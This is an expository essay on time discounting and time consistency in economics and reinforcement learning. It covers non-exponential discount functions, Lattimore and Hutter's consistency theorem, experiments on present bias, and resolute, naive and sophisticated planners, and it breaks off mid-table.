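# Time Consistency under Non-Exponential Discounting and the Planning-as-Inference Account of Motivation

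## Valuing rewards that come later

Time discounting means giving a reward less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it in models of saving and debt. Computer scientists use it in programs that learn from reward, partly because rewards summed over an endless future can add up to infinity, and then plans can't be ranked by their totals.

The weights on later rewards affect both how patient an agent is (an agent being anything that chooses, such as a person or a program) and whether it keeps to its plans. Under some weights, an agent makes a plan on Monday and drops it on Thursday, even though it has learned nothing new. What looks like impatience may also be a belief, for instance that the reward will probably never arrive. Planning as inference, a family of models that treat exponentiated reward as a probability, goes further and represents wanting an outcome as a kind of expectation.

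### A small decision problem

A woman orders either pizza or pasta for dinner every evening. She prefers pizza but dislikes eating the same dish twice in a row. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) use a similar example in *Time Consistent Discounting* to illustrate their formal set-up. With some numbers and an unreliable oven added, the example can introduce all the vocabulary a beginner needs.

The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next, which here is last night's dish. The *actions* are ordering pizza and ordering pasta. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after each action. Ordering pasta always brings pasta, while ordering pizza brings pizza nine times in ten and pasta otherwise, because the oven sometimes fails. The *reward* is a number for how good the evening turns out. Suppose pizza after pasta is worth 1, pasta after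 pizza 0.8, repeated pizza 0.5 and repeated pasta 0.3. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every situation the agent may meet, such as "order whatever I did not eat last night". It is a complete plan because it covers the evenings when the oven fails as well as those when it works.

To compare policies the agent needs one more ingredient, the *discount function* d(t), which is the weight it gives to a reward t steps away. An immediate reward has full weight, so d(0) = 1. The value of a policy is then the sum of its expected rewards, each multiplied by its weight:

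V = d(0)·E[r₀] + d(1)·E[r₁] + d(2)·E[r₂] + …

where E[rₜ] is the average reward at step t over everything that might happen under that policy.

Say she ate pasta yesterday, considers only tonight and tomorrow, and gives tomorrow a weight of 0.8. If she alternates, she orders pizza tonight, with an expected reward of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. Tomorrow she will probably be in the "pizza" state and order pasta for a reward of 0.8, but with probability 0.1 the oven will have failed tonight and she will try pizza again. Tomorrow's expected reward is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.93 = 0.813. The value of alternating is 0.93 + 0.8 × 0.813, or about 1.58. Ordering pizza both nights has a value of about 1.39, so she should alternate.

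This way of adding up the future goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson's 1937 discounted-utility model, which ranks streams of consumption by the sum of each period's utility times a weight that shrinks by the same proportion every period. Samuelson did not present it as a theory of how people behave or should behave. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fiévet, 2022) argues that Samuelson's paper was mainly about measuring utility and addressed choice over time only indirectly. Economists adopted the model almost at once, even though Samuelson himself called the assumption that people maximise such a sum "completely arbitrary" (quoted in Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002, *Time Discounting and Time Preference*).

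### Four discount functions

Samuelson's weights are exponential. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) allows any discount function d that gives each whole-number delay a weight between 0 and 1, provided that d(0) = 1. Four such functions are used most in the literature. The table gives their weights at five delays, with parameter values chosen to make the shapes easy to compare.

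| Discount function | Formula for d(t) | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 5 | t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.8 | γ^t | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.5 | 1/(1 + kt) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.7, δ = 0.9 | 1 at t = 0, then βδ^t | 1 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Constant horizon, H = 5 | 1 if t < H, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

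The exponential weight falls by a fifth at every step, however far off the reward is. The hyperbolic weight falls by a third in the first step but by less than 8% between delays 10 and 11, so it starts below the exponential curve and ends above it. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting roughly approximates this shape with one large drop between now and the next step (37% here), followed by a steady 10% drop at each later step. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced it in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about the next, and Jon Elster applied it to a single person in 1979. It has been popular since the 1990s because it is much easier to calculate with than the hyperbola.

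An agent with constant-horizon discounting looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. Lattimore and Hutter's definition includes delays below H, whereas Skalse and Abate's "bounded planning" includes delays up to and including n, so their n = 4 corresponds to H = 5 in the table.

Hyperbolic discount weights shrink so slowly that a reward of 1 at every step forever has infinite value. Lattimore and Hutter therefore allow hyperbolic discounting only in environments whose later rewards shrink fast enough to keep the total finite, and Skalse and Abate work mostly with problems that are sure to end within a fixed number of steps.

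The reason to use a non-exponential curve is that people's discount rates seem to fall as the delay grows. Frederick and colleagues report a 1981 experiment in which Richard Thaler asked people how much money, paid later, would be as good as $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. These imply annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%, whereas an exponential discounter would have given the same rate for all three delays.

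The evidence that discount rates decline with delay is less clear than it looks, though. Daniel Read found in 2001 that people discounted a two-year interval less than its three eight-month parts taken together, yet discounted the three parts at about the same rate. This suggests that the rate depends on how long an interval is rather than how far off it lies. When Frederick and colleagues pooled estimates across studies, the decline in rates disappeared once they left out studies with horizons of a year or less.

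### Date, moment and delay

The letter t in these formulas can be confusing. Suppose a payment is due on the 30th of the month. The date of the reward is fixed at the 30th. The moment of evaluation is the day on which the agent thinks about the payment, so it moves forward as the month passes. The delay is the number of days between the two: 29 on the 1st, ten on the 20th, and zero on the 30th.

Lattimore and Hutter keep the three apart by giving each weight two indices. Write w(k, t) for the weight that an agent gives, at moment k, to a reward dated t. *Sliding discounting* means that only the delay counts:

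w(k, t) = d(t − k)

The agent applies the same discount curve every day, measured from that day. Under *dated discounting*, by contrast, each calendar date keeps its weight relative to every other date, whenever the agent does the weighing. Multiplying all the weights at some moment by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking of plans, so the agent can use one fixed list of weights c(t) at every moment, with w(k, t) = c(t).

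A caretaker whose contract ends on 31 December cares equally about every day of the contract and not at all about January. This is dated discounting, in the form Lattimore and Hutter call a fixed lifetime. A planner who always looks five days ahead, today included, instead uses the sliding form of the constant-horizon function from the table. A reward on 20 December has weight 1 for the caretaker all month, but for the planner its weight is 0 up to the 15th and 1 from the 16th, although nothing about the reward has changed.

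Exponential discounting fits both descriptions. Its sliding weight γ^(t − k) equals γ^t divided by γ^k, and at any moment k that divisor is the same for all dates, so the dates keep their relative weights. This makes exponential discounting time-consistent, meaning that in every environment, a plan that is best now still ranks best at every later moment. Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that no other sliding discounting has this property.

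An agent's discount rate may also change over time. Frederick and colleagues imagine a person who discounts exponentially at one rate today and at another tomorrow. Either rate would produce consistent plans if it stayed fixed, but the person's plans can change overnight because the rate does. This is plausible if Lattimore and Hutter are right that people become less short-sighted as they grow older.

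### The $110 and the $100

Many people say they would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but when offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow, they take the $100. A sliding hyperbola reproduces this pattern. With k = 0.5 per day, the distant $110 is worth 110/16.5 = 6.67 and the distant $100 is worth 100/16 = 6.25, so the agent plans to wait for the $110. Eight days before the smaller payment, both are worth 20, and from then on the agent prefers the $100. On the thirtieth day, the $100 has its full value and the $110 is worth 110/1.5, about 73. This change in the ranking of two dated rewards as they draw nearer is called a *preference reversal*.

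Exponential discounting cannot produce this reversal. The agent prefers the $110 if γ is above 100/110 (about 0.91) and the $100 if γ is below that, whether it compares them on the first day or the thirtieth.

Laboratory experiments readily show this pattern. In *Preference Reversals Due to Myopic Discounting of Delayed Reward*, published in *Psychological Science*, 34 of 36 subjects switched from the larger, later reward to the smaller, earlier one as the delays to both shrank. But Frederick and colleagues point out that subjects in such studies choose between today and tomorrow, and between day 30 and day 31, at the same point in time. Nobody asks them again a month later. Concluding that they would change their minds by then requires assuming that they would apply the same discount curve from the new date.

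Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, ran experiments that could test this assumption. He separates time consistency from two other properties. Choices made at one moment are *stationary* if delaying both rewards by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. The $110 pattern violates stationarity. Preferences are *time-invariant* if a ranking by delay that holds today will also hold later. In the wording of the essay *Time consistency and stationarity*, someone who now prefers X in n units of time to Y in m units will still prefer X in n units to Y in m units after some time has passed. Sliding discounting has this property.

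At least half of Halevy's subjects were time-consistent, and only three-quarters of those made stationary choices. So some people rank near and distant pairs of rewards differently in a single session but keep to their ranking as the dates approach, which they could not do if they applied the same discount curve from each new date. About half of the inconsistent subjects had stationary preferences, so their tastes changed between sessions for some other reason. The $110 answer alone is therefore weak evidence that a person will abandon a plan.

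### Risk, belief and survival

The weights so far could express plain impatience. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that points to a different cause, the risk that the reward never comes. Suppose a stranger offers you $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow. You may well take the million, because he might break his promise. If he offers the same sums in 365 and 366 days, waiting the extra day looks better, because a promise that has held for a year will probably hold for one more day.

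That thought is an instance of Bayesian conditioning. A *prior* is the set of probabilities an agent gives to the possibilities before seeing some piece of evidence. *Conditioning* multiplies each of them by the probability of the evidence under that possibility, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rescaled probabilities are the *posterior*. Suppose the stranger is either reliable, with a 1% chance of breaking the promise on any day, or flighty, with a 20% chance, and you initially think the two equally likely. The probability that the promise still stands after ten days is 0.99^10, about 0.90, if he is reliable and 0.8^10, about 0.11, if he is flighty. If it does still stand, your posterior that he is reliable is 0.90/(0.90 + 0.11), or roughly 0.89. The stranger has not changed, but your estimate of the risk that he breaks the promise on the next day has fallen from 10.5%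 to 3%.

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) applies to discounting two terms from the statistics of lifetimes that describe such risks. The *survival function* S(t) is the probability that rewards have not stopped by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. In the example, S(10) is about 0.506 and S(11) about 0.491. If rewards are still running when an agent reaches time t₀, its probability that they will last until t₁ is S(t₁)/S(t₀), so the chance of getting from day 10 to day 11 is 0.491/0.506, or about 97%. The *hazard rate* is the risk that rewards stop now, given that they have not stopped already. In discrete steps, it is the remaining 3%. In continuous time, it is h(t) = −S′(t)/S(t), the rate at which S falls as a proportion of its current value.

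If the hazard rate is a known constant λ, then S(t) = e^(−λt), which is exponential discounting with γ = e^(−λ). Fedus and colleagues therefore interpret γ as the probability of continuing at each step. For example, a γ of 0.8 corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.22.

Suppose an agent wants a reward next year exactly as much as a reward today but thinks that rewards may stop. If it is also neutral about risk, it multiplies each future reward by S(t). Its weights may then match those of an impatient agent, in which case the formula for V doesn't distinguish the two. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason for caring less about a later consequence, including uncertainty, and "time preference" only for the preference for having utility sooner. One can also drop the discount function and write the risk into the transition probabilities, an option that Lattimore and Hutter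 find elegant.

This raises two questions. When will an agent still want to follow tomorrow the plan it judges best today? And to what extent can anyone distinguish what an agent wants from what it believes, even with unlimited records of its behavior?

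## When a discount function makes plans inconsistent

An agent will follow tomorrow the plan it judges best today, in every problem it could face, if and only if its discounting is dated, which means that the relative weights of future dates never change. Lattimore and Hutter prove this for agents that act in discrete steps in environments that may involve chance, and they let the discounting change in any way from one step to the next.

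### The theorem and its proof

As before, w(k, t) is the weight that an agent gives, at moment k, to a reward dated t. Number the moments 1, 2, 3 and so on. The theorem is that discounting is time-consistent if and only if, for each moment k, there is a number α_k such that

w(k, t) = α_k · w(1, t) for every date t from k on.

Earlier dates don't matter, because the agent can't affect them at moment k. The number α_k has to be positive, since weights are never negative and Lattimore and Hutter require an agent to care about at least one date still to come.

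To prove one direction, suppose the condition holds. At moment k the agent values each policy by summing w(k, t)·E[rₜ] over the remaining dates. Replacing each w(k, t) with α_k · w(1, t) and factoring out α_k leaves the policy's value under the first moment's weights. This factor doesn't affect the ranking, so the policy that was best at the first moment is still best at moment k. The argument assumes nothing about the environment, so it holds in every environment.

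For the other direction, suppose that the agent keeps to its plans in every environment. Then it does so in very simple ones, and Lattimore and Hutter need only one simple kind. At moment k the agent chooses between a reward r₁ on date t₁ and a reward r₂ on a later date t₂, and nothing else ever pays. By the first moment's weights, the later reward is better if

r₂/r₁ > w(1, t₁)/w(1, t₂)

and by the weights of moment k, it is better if

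r₂/r₁ > w(k, t₁)/w(k, t₂).

The ratio on the right is how many times larger the later reward must be for the agent to wait for it. If this ratio is different at moment k than at moment 1, the agent will be inconsistent when offered two rewards whose own ratio lies between those two values. It will plan to take one reward and then take the other.

For example, suppose the earlier and later dates have weights 0.5 and 0.4 at the first moment, and 0.9 and 0.6 at moment k. To prefer waiting, the agent needs the later reward to be more than 1.25 times the earlier one at the first moment, and more than 1.5 times at moment k. If the rewards are 0.5 on the earlier date and 0.7 on the later one, their ratio is 1.4. The agent first compares 0.25 with 0.28 and plans to wait, but at moment k it compares 0.45 with 0.42 and takes the earlier reward. The same reversal occurs with the $100 and the $110, whose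 ratio is 1.1, because the hyperbolic agent needs a ratio above 1.03 to wait the extra day when the choice is a month away, and above 1.5 on the day itself.

A time-consistent agent therefore trades off rewards at t₁ and t₂ at the same rate at both moments, so the weights of t₁ and t₂ have changed by the same factor. The same holds for t₂ and a third date t₃. Since t₂ belongs to both pairs, all three weights have changed by the same factor. Repeating this argument for later dates shows that a single factor α_k applies to every date.

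Zero weights need a separate check because one can't divide by them. Suppose a date has zero weight at moment 1 but positive weight at moment k. At moment 1, the agent would trade any reward on that date for even a tiny reward on a date with positive weight. At moment k, it would refuse that trade if the tiny reward were small enough, so this case also produces a reversal.

### Strotz's result

The theorem leads quickly to what Strotz found in 1955. Under sliding discounting, w(k, t) = d(t − k), so a reward dated t has weight d(t − 1) at moment 1 and d(t − 2) at moment 2. Time consistency requires that

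d(t − 2) = α₂ · d(t − 1) for every t from 2 on.

Each weight is therefore the previous weight divided by α₂. Starting from d(0) = 1, this gives d(1) = 1/α₂, d(2) = (1/α₂)², and in general d(n) = γ^n with γ = 1/α₂, which is exponential discounting. This includes the case of no discounting, γ = 1, as long as the total reward stays finite.

Tomorrow, a sliding agent will discount the wait from then until the day after exactly as it now discounts the wait from today until tomorrow. For its plans to stay consistent, it must already discount both waits by the same proportion today, so the weight must fall by that proportion at every step.

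The hyperbola with k = 0.5 fails this test because it falls by a third in the first step and by a quarter in the second. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting fails only at the first step, so an agent that uses it can reverse its preference between two future rewards only when the earlier one falls due. A constant horizon fails at its far edge, where a date goes from having no weight to having full weight.

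A mixture of exponential discount functions also makes plans inconsistent. For example, averaging 0.9^t and 0.5^t gives 1, 0.70 and 0.53 as the first three weights, so the weight falls by 30% and then by 24%. Ekeland and Lazrak (2008), in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent*, find such a mixture in a model of a government that maximises the discounted lifetime utilities of living and future citizens. The government and the citizens all discount exponentially, but if the government's rate differs from theirs, the best plan for the economy is one that later governments will want to revise.

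### Non-exponential weights that keep their plans

Strotz's result applies to discounting that slides with the present, a condition that textbook summaries often omit when they shorten the result to "hyperbolic discounting is time-inconsistent". The theorem doesn't restrict the shape of the first moment's weights. An agent that uses the same list of weights over calendar dates at every moment is time-consistent, whatever the weights are. The list can drop to zero at the end of December, as the caretaker's does, give Sundays double weight, or follow a hyperbola. Lattimore and Hutter point out that every time-consistent discounting comes from such a list, up to rescaling.

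Suppose an agent at time 0 has hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + t) and must choose between a reward of 10 at time 10 and a reward of 15 at time 12. The first is worth 10/11, about 0.91, and the second 15/13, about 1.15, so the agent plans to wait for the 15. Whether it keeps to this plan depends on whether it later measures t from the current time or still from time 0.

| Moment of evaluation | Sliding: 10 at time 10 | Sliding: 15 at time 12 | Dated: 10 at time 10 | Dated: 15 at time 12 |
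|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.15 | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.91 | 1.15 |

The sliding agent is indifferent between the two rewards at time 7. At time 10 it values the earlier reward at 10 and the later one at 5, so it takes the earlier one. The dated agent still weights the rewards by 1/11 and 1/13, so it waits for the later one.

Under those fixed weights, an immediate reward at time 10 has a weight of only 1/11. Multiplying all the weights by 11 doesn't change how the agent ranks its options, and it gives an immediate reward weight 1 and a reward n steps later weight 11/(11 + n), or 1/(1 + n/11). This is still a hyperbola, but a much flatter one than the agent started with. An agent with dated hyperbolic weights therefore grows more patient over time, by just enough to keep its plans. It needs some reason to discount this way, such as uncertainty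 about how long its rewards will last, and it must keep track of how long ago it started.

### "In every environment"

Time consistency requires an agent to keep its plans in every possible environment, so an agent that lacks it may still keep every plan it ever makes. The sliding agent in the example reverses only if it is free to choose after time 7. If it must commit at time 5, it picks the 15 and its inconsistency never affects its choice. Reversal also depends on the sizes of the rewards. Between time 0 and time 10, the ratio of later to earlier reward that the agent needs in order to wait from date 10 to date 12 rises from 1.18 to 3. It would therefore prefer the 10 throughout if the later reward were 11, and would wait throughout if it were 35.

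Lattimore and Hutter note that many game-playing programs search a fixed number of moves ahead, which makes them constant-horizon agents. Serious inconsistency still seems rare among them, presumably because few strategic games arrange their rewards in a way that produces it. A record of kept plans is therefore only weak evidence of time-consistent discounting, while a single reversal is strong evidence against it if the agent learned nothing new in between and was not indifferent.

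### Discounting that is nearly consistent

A program that discounts exponentially can still be slightly inconsistent because computers round numbers and it can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. Lattimore and Hutter show that slight inconsistency does limited harm, at least when the time horizon is not too long.

They measure the harm as regret. This is the value that an agent loses, by the first moment's weights, if it replans at every step (as a naive agent does) instead of following its first plan. To measure how far the weights of two moments differ, let D(j, k) be the sum of the absolute differences between w(j, t) and w(k, t) over all dates t from the later of the two moments on. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

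regret ≤ ε + D(1, T) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(T − 1, T)

where T is the first moment at which the original plan has no more than ε of expected value still to come.

Lattimore and Hutter omit the proof for lack of space, but we can see roughly why the bound should hold. When the weights change from those of moment k to those of moment k + 1, the difference in value between two policies changes by at most D(k, k + 1), because no reward is larger than 1. So if the agent switches to a new plan at moment k + 1, the new plan is worse than the old one by at most D(k, k + 1), judged by the weights of moment k. The bound adds up these losses.

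Suppose an agent has exponential weights with γ = 0.9 and ignores everything 100 or more steps away. The bound on its regret is less than 0.0005, while the most it could collect is about 9. If it looks only ten steps ahead, the bound is 4.1 out of a possible 5.9, which guarantees very little. Both calculations use the weights 0.9^t. The weights 0.9^(t − k) give the same rankings, but they would make D large even without a cut-off, so one has to put the weights of different moments on a common scale before applying the bound.

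The bound cannot be much smaller without added assumptions. Lattimore and Hutter show this with an agent that gives a small weight δ to every future date up to some last one, and no weight to the present. Only one date's weight changes from one moment to the next, so each D is δ. At any step, the agent can start a stream of rewards close to 1 that runs to the end, and each step of waiting makes the stream very slightly better. At the first moment, it plans to start at step 2. When step 2 comes, that step's reward has no weight, so by its current weights the agent loses nothing by waiting and gets a slightly better stream. It keeps postponing the start and ends up with about one reward.

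Over T steps the agent loses about Tδ, which is also roughly the bound. However small δ is, the loss is large if T is large enough. An engineer who wants an agent to keep its plans over a long period therefore has to keep the sum of the changes small, because keeping each change small may not be enough.

### Three properties and one test

The difference between sliding and dated discounting matters for experiments on people too. One can test each of Halevy's three properties (stationarity, time invariance and time consistency) by comparing two answers to the same kind of question. Imagine asking someone how much money a week later would be as good as $100. You can ask in three ways:

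- today, about a payment today and one next week (call the answer *near*);
- today, about a payment in week 4 and one in week 5 (*far*);
- in week 4, about the same two payments in weeks 4 and 5 (*revisited*).

Stationarity implies that near equals far, time invariance that near equals revisited, and time consistency that far equals revisited. If any two of these equalities hold, so does the third. Halevy uses the same substitution to prove this for all payments and delays, without assuming that people multiply rewards by weights. For someone who does, time invariance amounts to sliding discounting, and adding time consistency then implies stationarity, which is Strotz's result.

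In the $110 pattern, the near and far choices differ, so time invariance and time consistency can't both hold, but the pattern doesn't show which of them fails. The caretaker whose contract ends in December gives similar answers: on 1 December he would wait from the 10th to the 11th for an extra $10, but not from 31 December to 1 January. He is still time consistent, because he will never change his mind about either choice. The essay *Time consistency and stationarity* even claims that stationarity has no intuitive appeal, whereas agreeing with one's future self has some.

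Halevy collected all three answers from first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. He used their weekly tutorials so that they could collect a later payment without an extra trip. The students chose between $100 and amounts from $99 to $110 a week later, and the amount at which they switched was their answer. They did the same for sums of about $10, then chose again four weeks later. They knew from the start that a coin toss would decide which round counted, so some might have given the same answers twice as a hedge. To check for this, Halevy ran a second version with a five-week gap. Those students knew only that there would be a second part, and he paid them according to their later choices. The table shows the $100 answers, counting only exact matches.

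| Answers | Time-consistent? | Main experiment (117 students) | Second version (59 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three equal | Yes | 41 (35%) | 22 (37%) |
| Far = revisited, near differs | Yes | 15 (13%) | 3 (5%) |
| Near = revisited, far differs | No | 12 (10%) | 6 (10%) |
| Near = far, revisited differs | No | 25 (21%) | 12 (20%) |
| All three different | No | 24 (21%) | 16 (27%) |

By this count, 48% of the students in the main experiment and 42% in the second version were time-consistent. Halevy's "at least half" comes from a looser count that treats answers one dollar apart as possibly equal, because the lists moved in one-dollar steps. The figures are then 60% and 56%. The similar results in the two versions suggest that hedging didn't produce the consistency.

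A researcher who asked only the first day's questions would have misjudged 40 of the 117 students in the main experiment. Fifteen gave different near and far answers but were time-consistent, and 25 gave equal answers but later changed their minds. A sliding agent that discounts the near future more steeply belongs in the table's third row, but only three of the 12 students in that row were more impatient about the immediate payment than about the distant one. In the second version of the experiment, five of the six students in that row were.

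Halevy suggests two reasons for answers that vary with time. A student may not trust the experimenter at first, and so want money at once, yet expect to be willing to wait another week if the payment is still on offer in week 4. Such a student is non-stationary but consistent. A student may also be short of cash on one of the two days. In the main experiment, 25 students took every immediate payment in at least one of the two lists that offered them, and only four of these students were time-invariant. But only 55% of the remaining students were consistent by the strict count, so shortage of cash can't be the whole explanation.

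### Money and work

Choices between payments of money are a doubtful measure of time preference, because they may reflect interest rates more than patience. A person who can borrow or save should take whichever payment is worth more at the interest rate available to her, and then spend the money when she likes.

In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) had 102 subjects at Berkeley schedule work in a seven-week study that paid $100 at the end to those who completed everything. The tasks were transcribing blurry, meaningless Greek text and clearing rows in Tetris, and each took a little under a minute. In week 1, the subjects divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at several exchange rates. At one of these rates, doing a task in week 2 saved only half a task in week 3. In week 2, they divided the same tasks again without seeing their first answers, but now the earlier share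 was due that day. The experimenters then drew one of the decisions at random, with a 90% chance that it came from week 2, and the subjects had to carry it out.

The 80 subjects in the main analysis initially assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2, but when that week came they assigned 24.1, about 9% fewer. Fitting a quasi-hyperbolic discount function to the choices gives a β of 0.888 (standard error 0.033), where a β of 1 would mean no special weight on the present. The same people also divided sums of money between different weeks. For money, β was 0.974 using all the delays and 0.988 using only three-week delays, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. The two measures had almost no correlation across individuals (−0.05), so present bias in choices about money did not help predict who would put off work. The published article, *Working over Time*, reports the same contrast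 between effort and money.

This design tests time consistency directly because it compares the choices people make in advance with the ones they make when they revisit the same decision later. But nobody in week 1 chose between working that day and working a week later, so the experiment can't show whether people apply the same discount function to delays each time they make a choice, as the estimate of β assumes.

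Halevy also has doubts because the subjects made their first choices in a laboratory and their later ones online, and because the two sets of choices had very different chances of counting, which matters if people respond to risk in unusual ways. He adds that when Augenblick and colleagues made those chances equal in a follow-up study, the shift in effort was statistically significant only at high interest rates.

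Risk may also hide some of the inconsistency. Reddinger (2025), in a job market paper, had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with those made just before the work. The bias towards the present was far greater when a choice was certain to take effect. Most experiments use a random draw to decide which choice counts, so if this result holds up, their estimates of the bias are too low.

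Other studies also support a difference in present bias between money and effort, though it may be smaller than in the Berkeley study. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) covers 220 estimates of β from 28 articles in which subjects, as in the Berkeley study, divided a budget between dates. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied considerably, mostly according to whether the reward was money. The meta-analysis also found modest signs that researchers selectively report results showing present bias, and correcting for this weakened the effect of reward type. Cerrone et al. (2026) still describe present bias as robust for effort and often small or insignificant for money.

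People might put off work for reasons unrelated to discounting, such as an unexpectedly busy day. Someone who expects only such surprises should want to stay flexible. In week 4, Augenblick and colleagues let their subjects decide whether the advance choice or the later one would probably count in the next round. When neither option cost anything, 47 of the 80 favoured the advance choice. In the first round, these 47 had cut their immediate work by an average of 3.6 tasks, compared with 0.9 for the other 33. Hardly anyone would give up even 25 cents to have the advance choice favoured.

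## What an agent does when its later preferences differ

An agent whose preferences will change can keep to its first plan, replan as if its preferences won't change again, or plan around the changes. Strotz distinguished these three types in 1955. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (Huang and Nguyen-Huu, 2015) calls them pre-committed, naive and sophisticated agents. The pre-committed agent binds its later choices with something like a contract. Skalse and Abate replace it with a *resolute* agent, which keeps to its plan without anything to bind it.

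### Three policies at the gym

The definitions need a value function that keeps track of when discounting began. Let V(π, h, n) be the value of following policy π after history h, if the agent discounts as though n steps had already passed:

V(π, h, n) = d(n)·E[r₀] + d(n + 1)·E[r₁] + d(n + 2)·E[r₂] + …

Here rᵢ is the reward i steps after h. Write |h| for the number of steps in h. A policy π is then

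- *resolute* if, after every history h, no other policy has a higher V(·, h, |h|);
- *naive* if every action it takes after h is the first action of some policy that maximises V(·, h, 0);
- *sophisticated* if every action it takes after h has the highest value, discounted from that moment, given that π itself will choose all the later actions.

A resolute agent therefore behaves as if it had dated discounting, based on the curve it started with.

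Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with an agent that has the hyperbolic weights d(t) = 1/(1 + t). It first chooses between buying a gym membership (reward −1) and going home (0). If it buys, it then chooses between exercising (−16) and going home (0). If it exercises, it receives a reward of 30 one step later.

| Plan | Value at the start | Value after buying |
|---|---|---|
| Go home at once | 0 | |
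| Buy, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Buy, exercise, enjoy | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |

The resolute agent buys the membership and exercises, for a value of 1. The naive agent also buys it, expecting to exercise, but then prefers to go home and ends up with −1. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would not exercise after buying, so it chooses between −1 for buying and 0 for not buying, and goes home without a membership.

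Skalse and Abate prove that all three definitions give the same optimal policies under exponential discounting. In this example, buying is worthwhile if γ is above 0.59 and exercising is worthwhile if γ is above 0.53, so any exponential agent patient enough to buy will also exercise.

### What each agent has to compute

Programs usually find the best plan for an exponential discounter with the Bellman recursion, which works backwards and stores one number for each state s:

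V(s) = max over actions of E[r + γV(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. This works because moving a whole stream of rewards one step further away multiplies its value by γ, whatever the stream contains. A hyperbolic agent has no such factor. After buying, exercising and then enjoying the results is worth −1, but at the start the same two rewards contribute −16/2 + 30/3 = 2. No positive factor turns −1 into 2.

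The agent can instead store a value for each state and each number of steps n since discounting began:

W(s, n) = max over actions of E[d(n)·r + W(s′, n + 1)]

For the gym, the entries that matter are these:

| State | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to buy | 1 | | |
| Deciding whether to exercise | 0 | 2 | |
| About to enjoy the results | 30 | 15 | 10 |

The resolute agent optimises once and then moves one column to the right at every step, so it acts on the values 1, 2 and 10. The naive agent optimises again at every step, carries out only the first action of its new plan, and so always uses the first column. There, going home beats exercising by 0 to −1. (Skalse and Abate's printed formula for the resolute agent leaves out the weight on the current reward. Exercising would then score −16 + 10 = −6, and the agent would go home, contrary to their own definition.)

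The sophisticated agent uses *backward induction*. It works out what it will do at the last decision, then takes that choice as given when it considers the decision before. At each state it picks the action that is best with n = 0, but it must also store the value of that choice for larger n, because the same rewards are further away from earlier states. At the gym it finds that it would go home after buying, stores 0 for that state at every n, and compares −1 with 0 at the start. In continuous time, a similar complication appears in the equation that Ekeland and Lazrak derive for such agents. The equation has an extra term that depends on the whole future course of the solution, and this term reduces to the usual local term when the discount rate is constant.

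A resolute agent's choice can depend on how much time has passed as well as on its current state. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, the agent is in a certain state and can take 2 now or 3 one step later. If it starts there, it compares discounted values of 2 and 3/2 and takes the 2. If it started two steps earlier, it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits for the 3. In problems that must end within a fixed number of steps, naive and sophisticated agents can always use a rule that depends on the state alone.

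### A reward that is always one step away

Replanning can do far more harm than it does in the gym example. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that may claim a single reward at any step, after which it gets nothing more. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. The agent has a constant horizon of H = 2, so it considers only rewards at the current step and the next one.

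At step 1 the agent prefers 2/3 at step 2 to 1/2 now, so it waits. At step 2 it prefers 3/4 at step 3 to 2/3 now, so it waits again. The reward always grows, and the next step is always inside the horizon. A naive agent therefore waits forever and collects nothing, even though it always plans to claim the reward at the next step. An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 would wait until step 3, because the discounted reward there, 0.9² × 3/4 or about 0.61, is higher than at any other step.

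Hyperbolic agents can get stuck in the same way. Huang and Nguyen-Huu describe a smoker whose cost of quitting grows as e^(s/2) with the delay s, and whose discount weight is 1/(1 + s). The discounted cost is lowest at s = 1, where it is about 18% below the cost of quitting at once. The smoker therefore always plans to quit one unit of time from now and never does.

### A game between successive selves

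A sophisticated agent treats its choices at different times as the moves of different players, each with its own weights. A *subgame-perfect equilibrium* is a policy that no player would want to deviate from alone after any history, including histories the policy would never lead to. Phelps and Pollak used this idea in 1968 to model generations that can't bind their successors.

Lattimore and Hutter illustrate this with an agent whose weights for steps 1, 2 and 3 are [2, 1, 2] at the first step and [*, 3, 1] at the second, where the asterisk marks a step already past. Only the ratios between weights matter, so the weight on the present need not be 1. At the first step, the agent can take a reward of 4 and finish, or take 1 and continue. If it continues, it can take 3 at the second step and finish, or take 1 at the second and 3 at the third.

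| Rewards | By the first step's weights | By the second step's weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 | |
| 1, 3, 0 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 9 |
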